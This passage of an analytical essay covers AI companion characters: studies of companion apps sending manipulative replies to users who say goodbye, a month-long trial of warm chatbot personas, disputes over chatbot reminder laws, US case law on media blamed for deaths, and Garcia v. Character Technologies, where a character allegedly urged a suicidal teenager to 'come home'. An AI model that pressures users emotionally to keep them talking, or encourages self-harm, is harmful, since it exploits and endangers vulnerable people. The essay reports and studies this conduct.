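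Plain chatbots can move people to act, so a character can influence its users without being more persuasive than an ordinary assistant. A company that argues fiction makes its characters harmless needs evidence that the fictional frame removes most of the effect a plain chatbot would have. The experiments on personality don't provide that evidence, because they compare one personality with another.

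### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they usually benefit when people use them for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11% and 23% of conversations, and were more likely to do so in longer ones.

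They then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", which is misleading because the apps' replies were real but the user was simulated. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so a friendly chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

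De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the clinging replies may have suited the character. A jealous boyfriend, for example, would be out of character if he cheerfully said goodbye. A company could fairly call a clinging reply good role-play, but it would still have to explain the reply's effect on the person trying to leave.

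To measure this, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, an AI companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a pleasant goodbye or with one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could leave whenever they liked. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the manipulative replies or a neutral goodbye, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the company deserved to be sued.

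| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Deserves to be sued (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 17 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 17 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 37 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Pleading that Jessie exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 31 |

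All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the pleasant goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to answer the other replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to the manipulation. Participants repeated that they were leaving in three-quarters of these conversations and were polite to Jessie in 43%.

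The arm-grabbing reply is about as close as these experiments come to open make-believe, yet it still changed what people did. Jessie grabs the user's arm in a stage direction between asterisks. Participants knew from the start that Jessie was an AI, and nobody could have believed that a text program was holding their arm. They stayed four times as long as people who got a pleasant goodbye, a difference of 47 seconds, and some stayed to ask whether Jessie was threatening them.

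An extra minute or so does no harm by itself. The time could add up for someone who says goodbye every night, but people might also learn to ignore the trick. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, which suggests it doesn't depend on a close bond. The most effective reply drew no more blame than an ordinary goodbye, so a company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would probably miss it.

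Users' accounts in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describe similar pressure in longer relationships. One woman's romance began when her AI companion ended an essay by thanking its "human partner". Other users described companions whose overly emotional language sometimes continued as the relationship ended. These accounts can't show how common such pressure is, but they come from people with a real attachment to lose, unlike most volunteers who talk to Jessie for 15 minutes.

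### A month with a friendly AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer, having 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions were characters of a sort, since they joked, expressed emotions and claimed life experiences they had never had.

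On 100-point scales, people who talked to the warm versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended than people who talked to the cold ones, and their wish for future AI companionship was about six points stronger. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging at first but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session, and they had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

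The trial also provides a little evidence about what people do. Kirk and colleagues measured "reliance", which combined acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Warmth raised reliance by 2.7 points, and talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. The measure was self-reported and didn't record what advice anyone followed. If the pattern is right, a company deciding which conversations need care should consider the subject as well as the character's manner.

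After a month with a warm version, people were also about five points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious and has feelings, although most still thought it wasn't. A single conversation had no such effect. Like the false claims in Appel and Richter's story, the chatbots' claims about themselves seem to have affected what people believed about the real world. But Kirk and colleagues did not present those claims as fiction, and the chatbots' general friendliness may have influenced people as much as their invented experiences did.

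### Labels and reminders

Fan and colleagues cite experiments by Gallegos and colleagues (2025) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which messages kept their persuasive effect even when labeled as AI-generated or possibly biased. This may be because learning who wrote an argument doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. Some people may even take the label as a recommendation, since Yazan and Verberne's results suggest that users are more willing to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert.

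These experiments are evidence against assuming that users are safe once they know they are talking to a machine. They don't show that a fiction disclaimer on a character is useless, because a person could reasonably ignore an AI label and still heed the disclaimer.

Some statutes now require companion apps to remind users repeatedly that they're talking to a chatbot. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, think the reminders could do harm. According to Michigan State University (2026), they made this argument in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, so it interprets earlier research rather than reporting a new experiment. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* says they cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companions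 weren't human and became strongly attached anyway.

They suggest that a reminder could even strengthen the attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because they believe a machine won't judge them or spread gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they also warn that telling a lonely user that the companion isn't human could deepen the user's distress, although the risk is probably lower in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. A single case can't show that a reminder would produce such a wish, but it is a good reason to test reminders before making them frequent.

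Reminders might still help. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that what people believe about an AI can shift over a month of conversation, so users who know at the start that nobody is there may become less sure. A reminder might slow that change. It could also make users more careful about advice, even if it doesn't affect attachment. In a US study reported in *CompanionSim* (2026), chatbots that mentioned being AI got lower ratings for likability and "cognitive trust" (roughly, confidence in their competence). Losing some of that confidence would be useful to someone taking medical advice from Dr. Vance, but it might be painful for someone who had no one else to talk to.

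Neither finding settles the dispute, because Kirk and colleagues didn't test reminders, and ratings of a chatbot don't show what happens to an attached user. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how to word reminders and when to pause them. If they are right that awareness doesn't prevent attachment, that weakens both the case for reminders and the fiction defence, which relies on the same awareness.

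### A trial of the fictional frame

The missing trial would need to vary the character and the fictional frame separately. Researchers could use one model with one set of claims, and have half the participants talk to a plain assistant and half to an invented doctor with a name, a backstory and a distinct manner. Within each half, a random selection would see a notice throughout the conversation saying that everything the speaker said was made up. A separate control group would chat about something unrelated, to show what people believe and do without persuasion. Comparing the persuasive effect with and without the notice would show how much protection the notice gives.

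Some of Green and Brock's participants forgot the labels, so it would help to ask everyone afterwards whether they took the conversation as fiction. Some of the claims should be false but harmless, on subjects that participants can't check from memory. The researchers would correct these claims at the end. They would measure opinions immediately and again two weeks later, count how often people came back without being asked, and offer a real choice such as signing a petition.

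Such a trial would have to be large. If 40% of people signed after a conversation without the notice and 30% signed after one with it, the trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect on opinions would take far more people. If an ordinary conversation shifted opinions by 0.15 standard deviations, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, and the notice halved that shift, the trial would need roughly 2,800 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

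Companies have that many users. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a December 2025 field experiment in which a chatbot platform, Agnes AI, randomly assigned 9,586 new users a warm or neutral persona for 18 days. A company that believes its fiction disclaimer works could test different versions similarly and publish the results.

Even a good trial would leave out people in a crisis, the users who matter most in the lawsuits, because researchers can't ethically expose them to a character that might make things worse. Evidence about them will have to come mainly from records of actual conversations, which can show what a character said and what the person did next, but not what would have happened without the character.

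## Books, songs and games blamed for deaths: the American decisions before chatbots

American courts faced that gap in the evidence long before anyone sued a chatbot company. From the 1970s, families sued over deaths they blamed on television, songs and games, and nearly always lost. Judges gave four main reasons, often several in the same case: the company owed the victim no duty of care, it could not have foreseen the death, words and pictures are not products, and the First Amendment protects them.

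Companies that offer AI characters can draw on all four. But most of these lawsuits ended on a motion to dismiss or its state equivalent, before anyone had tested the families' evidence, and the judges did not decide that stories and songs have no influence.

### Duty and foreseeable harm

In 1977 Ronny Zamora, a teenager in Miami Beach, shot and killed his 83-year-old neighbour. After his conviction, he and his parents sued the three national television networks. They claimed that he had been addicted to violent programmes since the age of five, and that the networks should have taken care not to incite him to copy what he saw. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed the case in *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979).

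The judge found no existing rule that required networks to protect viewers in this way, and thought a new one would leave them unsure what they could broadcast. They would have to anticipate that a child would watch enormous amounts of violence, that his parents would let him, and that he would respond by killing someone. Such a duty would make it risky to broadcast *Hamlet*, Grimms' fairy tales or John Wayne films. The judge accepted that science might one day justify more limits on television.

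Zamora's complaint was unusually vague because it identified no programme and no point in those ten years when the networks' duty began. A family with a chatbot transcript has a much more specific complaint, because the transcript records what the character said and when.

Lawyers now call this kind of claim negligent publication. According to Freedom Forum's *When Publishers Are Responsible for Harm*, the person suing must show that the creator knew, or should have known, that the audience would rely on the content or act on it. This is hard to show when the work is a fantasy game.

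Sheila Watters sued TSR, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, after her son, Johnny Burnett, killed himself in 1987. He had played the game with his friends for several years. She claimed that it had taken over his mind, and that TSR should not have sold it to "mentally fragile persons" without a warning. A trial judge ruled for TSR on First Amendment grounds. In *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, also ruled for TSR. It relied on Kentucky's ordinary negligence law and avoided the constitutional question.

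TSR had sold more than a million copies of the game, and the court thought the only practical way to keep it from every fragile player was to stop selling it. The booklets never mentioned suicide and made it clear that this was a "let's pretend" game. Burnett's own mother had not foreseen his death, so the court had no reason to think that a distant publisher could have.

The case also failed on causation. Courts generally treat suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. The Sixth Circuit listed exceptions, such as when a jailer knows a prisoner is suicidal and fails to take precautions, or when a person is too delirious to understand the act. Watters had no evidence for any of them, and the court said there was no way of knowing whether her son would have lived if he had never played.

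Twelve years later, the same appeals court considered a lawsuit over a school shooting. Michael Carneal, aged 14, had killed three students at his Kentucky high school in December 1997. The victims' families sued 21 media companies over violent films, games and websites that they said had motivated him, according to *High Court Declines Kentucky Case Blaming School Violence on Media* (Walsh, 2003). The defendants included Nintendo and Sony (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Dismissal of video game lawsuit upheld on appeal*, 2002).

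The families lost *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* in the Sixth Circuit in 2002, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. According to LexPlug's summary, the court's main reason was that the link was too remote, because Carneal's reaction was too peculiar to him for the companies to have foreseen it. The companies were also generally entitled to assume that other people would not commit deliberate crimes.

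These rulings on foreseeability depended heavily on what the companies could know. TSR sold boxes of booklets and never heard from Burnett. If he had written to TSR every night about wanting to die, it would have been much harder to argue that the company could not have foreseen a suicide that surprised his own mother.

### Words are not products

Families also tried product liability claims, partly because strict liability can make a seller pay for a dangerous defect even if the seller was careful. In *Watters*, the Sixth Circuit found no case in which a court had extended strict liability to words or pictures.

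In November 1997 a boy named Yancy stabbed his 13-year-old friend, Noah Wilson, to death. Noah's mother sued Midway, the maker of the fighting game Mortal Kombat, for a design defect and for failing to warn of the danger. She alleged that Yancy was addicted to the game, believed he was a character called Cyrax, and had copied Cyrax's way of killing.

Her lawyers argued that the game differed from a film because the player takes part, and that its technology and content had merged into a single product. Similar arguments are made about chatbots. In *Wilson v. Midway Games, Incorporated* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut called the complaint skilful but dismissed it.

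A product is normally a tangible thing, but Noah's mother alleged that images and ideas had caused the harm. The judge considered these equally intangible whether someone watched them passively or controlled them with buttons. She saw no persuasive reason to treat the new technology differently from cinema when it first arrived.

The Connecticut judge was more sympathetic than the Sixth Circuit on one point, though. Midway argued that it owed Noah no duty and that Yancy's crime broke the chain of causation. The judge refused to dismiss the case on those grounds without more evidence, because the complaint made extensive allegations about what Midway could have foreseen. Another claim, that Midway's marketing to adolescents was an unfair trade practice, failed because the lawyers had served the lawsuit 27 days late, so the court never decided whether the marketing was lawful.

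Courts have also refused to treat the words in nonfiction books as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check its accuracy.

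The Connecticut judge pointed out that the mushroom case involved a different kind of harm, because the pickers were following instructions, while Yancy had allegedly been inspired or "brainwashed" by what he saw. But the mushroom guide's publisher won even though the guide was nonfiction. If the law protects a false statement of fact about a poisonous mushroom, the protection can't depend on the work being fiction. A chatbot company can therefore use these precedents without proving that its characters are fictional, but calling them fictional may add little to its case.

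The line between a product and the ideas in a book is not entirely clear. The Connecticut judge cited a 1983 decision, *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co.*, which treated a navigation chart for pilots as a product. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit explained such rulings by comparing charts to a compass, a technical tool rather than a book of ideas. That distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds, since an inaccurate chart or mushroom guide can kill someone who trusts it.

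### Incitement

A family that could prove carelessness would still face a First Amendment defense. Judges worry that fear of paying damages could silence a publisher as effectively as fear of prison.

Families who blamed songs, films and games for violence usually tried to overcome this by showing incitement. The test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. Under *Brandenburg*, government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce lawless action right away and the speech is likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), a case about a shout at an antiwar demonstration, the Court held that a call to act at some indefinite later time is not enough.

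The test is deliberately hard to meet because it protects political agitators. A musician who wants to sell records is even less likely to meet it, as John McCollum's family found.

McCollum was 19 and had serious emotional problems and a history of alcohol abuse. He killed himself in October 1984 after an evening of listening to Ozzy Osbourne. His family sued Osbourne, CBS and others, alleging that the music, particularly the song "Suicide Solution", encouraged suicide. They also said that the defendants had knowingly marketed Osbourne as a cult figure to troubled young people, and that he addressed listeners as "you" so that fans could feel he was talking directly to them.

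Lawyers for CBS used a version of the fiction defence, arguing that Osbourne was no more responsible for his listeners than Shakespeare was for Hamlet's soliloquy or Tolstoy for the death of Anna Karenina (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The trial judge dismissed the case, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988).

The appeal judges found that the songs met neither condition of the incitement test. The songs contained no order to do anything at a particular time, and McCollum was not listening to "Suicide Solution" when he died. The family had to show that the defendants specifically intended a suicide, so it was not enough that they might have known some fans were fragile. The court held that Osbourne was free to sing that suicide was acceptable, if the song meant that. It added that no rational person would mistake a lyric for a literal command.

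That last remark is probably the closest any of these courts came to the fiction defence. The judges made this claim about audiences without evidence from any listeners. The experiments with stories count against a broad version of it, but the court's point was narrower, since a song can affect someone's mood or opinions without that person taking it as an order.

Other families also sued Osbourne and lost. In 1992 the Supreme Court let stand two rulings in his favour over the deaths of teenagers in Georgia, and similar suits in California and Nevada had already failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992).

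In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), lawyers for a nine-year-old girl said that the minors who attacked her had copied a television drama. The network allegedly knew of studies showing that susceptible viewers might imitate violence. The girl lost because the California Court of Appeal required incitement, and knowing about a danger without intending it was not enough.

The Connecticut judge took the same approach to Mortal Kombat. Noah's mother alleged that Midway intended to addict players, but not that it intended them to kill anyone. The judge contrasted her complaint with one about the film *Natural Born Killers*, in which the plaintiff alleged that the film-makers intended to cause crimes. A Louisiana court let that case continue, but the film-makers eventually won.

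In *Olivia N.*, the judges said that the First Amendment generally protects what the public media communicate, "including fictional material". So fiction gets the same protection as other material. Courts have also protected broadcasters that showed real stunts. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, lists the case of an 11-year-old who partly blinded himself copying a stunt from *The Mickey Mouse Club*.

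### Games as speech

The Connecticut judge decided *Wilson* before the Supreme Court had ruled on whether video games are speech. She reasoned that a game that merely imitates a pinball machine is not protected, but an interactive comic book is. She put Mortal Kombat with the comic books because the mother's complaint was about its plot, characters and images. In her view, interactivity strengthened the case for protection because it made the game's expressive elements more vivid.

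In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by seven votes to two, a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors and set fines of up to $1,000. Justice Scalia wrote for five of the seven that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with the virtual world.

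The Court recognised a few traditional exceptions to free speech protection, including incitement and obscenity, and said that legislatures could not add to them just because they thought a new kind of speech did more harm than good. It also found that the studies California relied on did not prove that violent games make children aggressive. Any effects were small and no different from those of other media, such as Saturday morning cartoons.

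California argued that games are special because the player takes part in the violence and decides how it ends. Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, replied that children had been choosing the plots of adventure books since at least 1969. The Court considered participation a matter of degree, reasoning that all good literature draws readers in and makes them argue with the characters. Justice Alito and Chief Justice Roberts agreed only with the result. Alito warned against assuming that a new technology is essentially the same as an older one.

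*Brown* was about a statute, so it did not decide when a game company might have to pay for an injury, but it does expose a tension in the fiction defence. A company that says its characters are only entertainment usually implies that they don't really affect anyone. The Supreme Court protects entertainment for nearly the opposite reason, that no one can safely separate it from the communication of ideas. Fiction can therefore be persuasive and still be protected under American law. Scalia quoted a 1948 decision that said "everyone is familiar with instances of propaganda through fiction".

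### A radio contest and a murder manual

Two well-known decisions went the other way. The first, *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), arose from a Los Angeles radio station's promotion. The station repeatedly announced where a disc jockey in a red car was going next and offered a prize to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers racing after the car forced another driver into the central divider, killing him.

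A jury found the station liable, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The court started from the general rule that everyone must use ordinary care to avoid injuring others, and said it was for the jury to decide whether the station could have foreseen a crash. The station was not excused by the fact that it had broadcast the game as entertainment and had not intended a crash. The court also rejected the First Amendment defence, reasoning that the amendment does not permit people to inflict physical injury merely because they do it with words.

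McCollum's family relied heavily on *Weirum*. The California Court of Appeal answered that Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier, so there was no "real time" urging and no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners. It suggested that the radio station's announcements in *Weirum* came close to incitement because they made a dangerous race so likely. The court was distinguishing a record from a live broadcast, but the real-time urging and interaction it found missing from the record describe a chatbot fairly well.

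The second decision concerned *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Press. In 1993 a contract killer used it to murder a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. A trial judge ruled for the publisher, but in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. The court distinguished detailed instructions for committing a crime from abstract advocacy of crime.

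To get a ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of that ruling only, that it had intended criminals to use the manual and that the manual had helped this killer. The Fourth Circuit thought its decision posed little threat to the makers of ordinary books and broadcasts, because they would almost never have such an intention. Paladin settled before trial, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

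### How much an AI character has in common with a song

Four features seem to have decided most of these cases: whether the audience was general, whether the text was fixed in advance, whether the defendant intended harm, and whether the words directly called for action. No single feature explains every result. *Hit Man* was a fixed text sold to the public, but Paladin's conceded intent outweighed that. In *Weirum*, the audience was general and nobody intended harm, but the station was urging listeners during a live broadcast to do something dangerous.

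Of the four, the lack of intent most clearly applies to AI characters. A company that offers doctor characters wants subscribers and doesn't want them to get ill. If a court treats incitement as the only way to overcome First Amendment protection, the company will usually win. The woman who follows Dr. Vance's advice would find the incitement test especially hard to meet, because it requires lawless action and stopping a medicine isn't lawless.

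A chatbot's audience differs from that of a book, song or game. Anyone may be able to open the Dr. Vance character, but each reply goes to one person and responds to what that person has just typed. This weakens the argument in *Watters* that a publisher can't know every player's state of mind. If a user has said in the chat that she is suicidal, the company doesn't have to interview her to find out. A court might well refuse to give the company a jailer's duties, but the company can't as easily claim that it had no way of knowing.

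A model also composes new sentences during the conversation. A company's best reply is probably to cite *Brown* and *Wilson* for the view that interactivity makes no difference. But a player of Mortal Kombat chose among moves and images that Midway's designers had already made, so the comparison with a book that lets the reader choose the next page is less convincing for a model. The company could also argue that harm is harder to foresee when the sentences are new, because nobody on its staff knew what Dr. Vance would say. *Weirum* may limit that argument, because the station could foresee the kind of accident that happened even though it didn't know which listener would crash or where.

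Whether there is a direct call to act depends on the transcript. A vampire character who describes the loneliness of immortality is not giving instructions, and neither was Osbourne. An AI doctor who says "Stop taking them tonight" about a user's tablets is telling a particular person to do something at a particular time, and nobody would read that as a poetic device. A human doctor who carelessly gave a patient the same advice could not defeat a malpractice claim by arguing that it was only words. Under the reasoning in *Winter*, someone who writes a medical book could usually avoid liability to a reader. An AI doctor has no licence or formal patients, and neither does a book, but it answers one person's question about her own tablets, as a human doctor would.

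The older decisions therefore give a chatbot company a serious defence, though a less secure one than Osbourne had, and the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) declined to treat them as decisive at the start of the case. The worry about timid characters still applies, and the California judges had a similar fear about musicians. But a company can have a character step out of its role in one conversation without changing the others, whereas Osbourne could not adjust a song for one listener in distress, nor Goethe a novel for one reader.

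## Garcia v. Character Technologies: are a character's words protected speech?

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, relied on decisions like these when Megan Garcia sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. It argued that the First Amendment barred her entire case because its characters' words were speech that its users had a right to receive. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before she or any higher court had decided whether an AI character's words are protected.

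### Setzer and the Daenerys character

Judge Conway summarised Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The case settled, so no jury heard the evidence for those allegations.

According to Garcia, Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked to a teacher character and a supposedly licensed therapist, among others, but mostly to characters from the fantasy television series *Game of Thrones*. He became especially attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the series. He also played a role, using names such as Daenero, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual.

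Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to Character.AI within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and gave up basketball. In his journal he wrote that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character, that he felt he had fallen in love with it, and that both of them got depressed when they were apart. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause.

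His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what she would say if he could come right away, it urged him to. He died by suicide shortly afterwards. (The order misprints the date of these messages as 2025.)

Before those last messages, Setzer had told the character that the world he was in was cruel, and that he would keep living and trying to get back to her. Garcia's complaint also cited characters' remarks about suicide, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) mentions an allegation that a chatbot asked him whether he had a plan. Someone who had read all of this might have understood "home" quite differently from someone who read only the last messages, which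 could belong to a love story in which a queen is waiting for her king. Dr. Vance's patient raised the same problem.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services and later licensed its model in a $2.7 billion deal. In testimony to the U.S. Senate, Garcia (2025) blamed the design of the chatbots, which she said the company had built to seem human, gain trust and keep children talking.

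### Arguing on behalf of users

A chatbot has no First Amendment rights of its own, as Judge Conway noted in a footnote. Character Technologies relied on listeners' rights instead. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives the example of *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. That right did not depend on whether the foreign senders had any right to send it.

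Garcia objected that the company could not rely on rights that belonged to its users. People in court normally have to assert their own rights. Judges make an exception for someone who has a close relationship with the people whose rights are at stake, if those people would have trouble protecting themselves. They apply this exception generously to sellers. Judge Conway cited a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men, who had to wait until 21 to buy weak beer that women could buy at 18.

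The judge thought Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could offer them. This helped the company, which no longer had to prove that anyone in particular was speaking when the Daenerys character replied. Its position was also slightly uncomfortable, because those users had included Setzer, Garcia's son.

### Why the comparison with games was not enough

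The company still had to show that its characters' output was speech. It called the output "pure speech" and compared it to conversations with computer-controlled characters in video games and with other people on social media, both of which courts have protected.

Judge Conway thought these comparisons were incomplete because the company had mostly asserted that a chatbot's output resembled protected media without explaining how. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court had explained what video games have in common with books and films. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts, the Court had reasoned that selecting and combining other people's posts is expressive. Conway wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

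The two sides also disagreed about whether intention mattered. When a protester burns a flag, courts ask whether the protester meant to convey a message, because burning things is not usually a way of communicating. Garcia wanted the judge to ask the same about a chatbot. The company replied that this test applies to conduct, not words. Judge Conway agreed that the test was designed for conduct. But she reasoned that if conduct has to be expressive to count as speech, then speech must be expressive too, so the company still had to address the question.

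To answer it, she turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, a separate opinion that considered different ways of using software to moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their decision to exclude a message. Barrett was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide which posts those are. She left open whether a human being has then made an expressive choice.

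Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's doubtful examples than like the algorithm that carries out its owners' decision. At that stage of the case, she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

Judge Conway's widely reported ruling is easy to overstate. At that early stage of the case, she left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, and she could have decided the question in the company's favour once she had evidence about how the characters worked. Lawyers elsewhere can cite her reasoning, but her order is not binding precedent, so other judges are free to reject it.

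### The critics

Judge Conway's use of Barrett's concurrence drew a lot of criticism. Clay Calvert had predicted in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025) that the case might influence both AI regulation and the scope of the First Amendment. After the ruling, he argued in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that Barrett was considering whether choosing among other people's posts is expressive, whereas a character produces new sentences. He also found it odd that Conway relied on an opinion about editors' choices just after accepting that the case was about users' right to receive the character's sentences.

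This objection is hard to answer. If Americans can have a right to read a pamphlet whose author has no First Amendment rights, it is unclear why their right to read a chatbot's reply should depend on whether a human chose the words.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free-speech group, added that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. It also disputed the idea that developers leave a model without direction, since they select its training material and then reward some kinds of answer over others. FIRE thought chatbots were obviously similar to games, because users of both develop a story by interacting with characters. It argued that the First Amendment protects reading *Game of Thrones* fan fiction and choosing what happens next, as well as talking to an actor dressed as Daenerys.

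In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, went further and argued that Barrett's doubts were mistaken even about social media. A studio might make a superhero film only to give audiences what they want, and the film would still be speech. Bambauer found it hard to imagine anything more expressive than words written to answer a person's own questions. She also noticed that, later in the same order, Judge Conway referred to "ideas or expressions" within the app. That may be a revealing slip or just loose wording.

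The critics are persuasive about the concurrence, but some of their warnings are about a ruling that Judge Conway did not make. FIRE suggested that the government might forbid AI systems from criticising officials, or make them omit the Tuskegee Airmen, a group of Black military pilots, from answers about history. The government could do this only if courts decided that chatbot output is never speech.

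FIRE replied that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first appeals decision on a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Hundreds of courts later followed that decision. This was a good reason to want a higher court to consider the question quickly. FIRE's examples also make it very unlikely that courts will exclude all chatbot output from the First Amendment. A law against chatbots that criticise the governor would be censorship even if no human had written the criticism.

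### Does speech need a speaker?

Garcia's lawyers answered that there is no speech without a human speaker. They argued that speech requires someone who intends to communicate a message, and that language models have no intentions in the human sense (Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*).

The plaintiffs cited a 1983 federal appeals decision about Blackie the Talking Cat. Blackie's owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech, and asked the public for contributions. When the city of Augusta, Georgia, made them buy a business licence, they sued. The court refused to consider whether the city had infringed Blackie's freedom of speech, because a cat is not a person and, it added, Blackie could speak for himself. Character Technologies replied that this passage was a humorous footnote that never addressed listeners' rights.

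Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that developers set rough parameters for a chatbot and then "it's on its own". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, disagrees. It submitted a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology explaining how people's decisions affect what a chatbot says. During training, for example, a company may instruct workers to reward answers that agree with the scientific consensus on climate change.

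That example shows that some answers reflect a human opinion, but such an opinion is harder to find in a particular line of role-play. Lee and Joseph's sample suggests that most creators contributed very little to what their characters said. People at the company shaped how its characters talked in general, but presumably nobody there decided that this character should ask a boy to come home.

Each side's position on whether the character's words are speech creates a problem for another part of its case. If the company claims Daenerys's lines as its own expression, it gives Garcia a reason to hold it responsible for them. Garcia's lawyers denied that anyone was speaking, but FIRE pointed out that in Garcia's complaint they had blamed the defendants' "words" and what the defendants had said to Setzer.

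Listeners' rights avoid both difficulties. In Walton's example, the cracks in a rock happen to spell out a story. If a government objected to the story and banned people from looking at the rock, it would be controlling what they read, even though no one wrote it. A ban on talking to Daenerys would restrict users in much the same way. Listeners' rights therefore seem a better basis for protecting AI characters' words than a search for the hidden author of each line. But a right to talk to a character doesn't settle whether the company providing it must take precautions to keep users safe.

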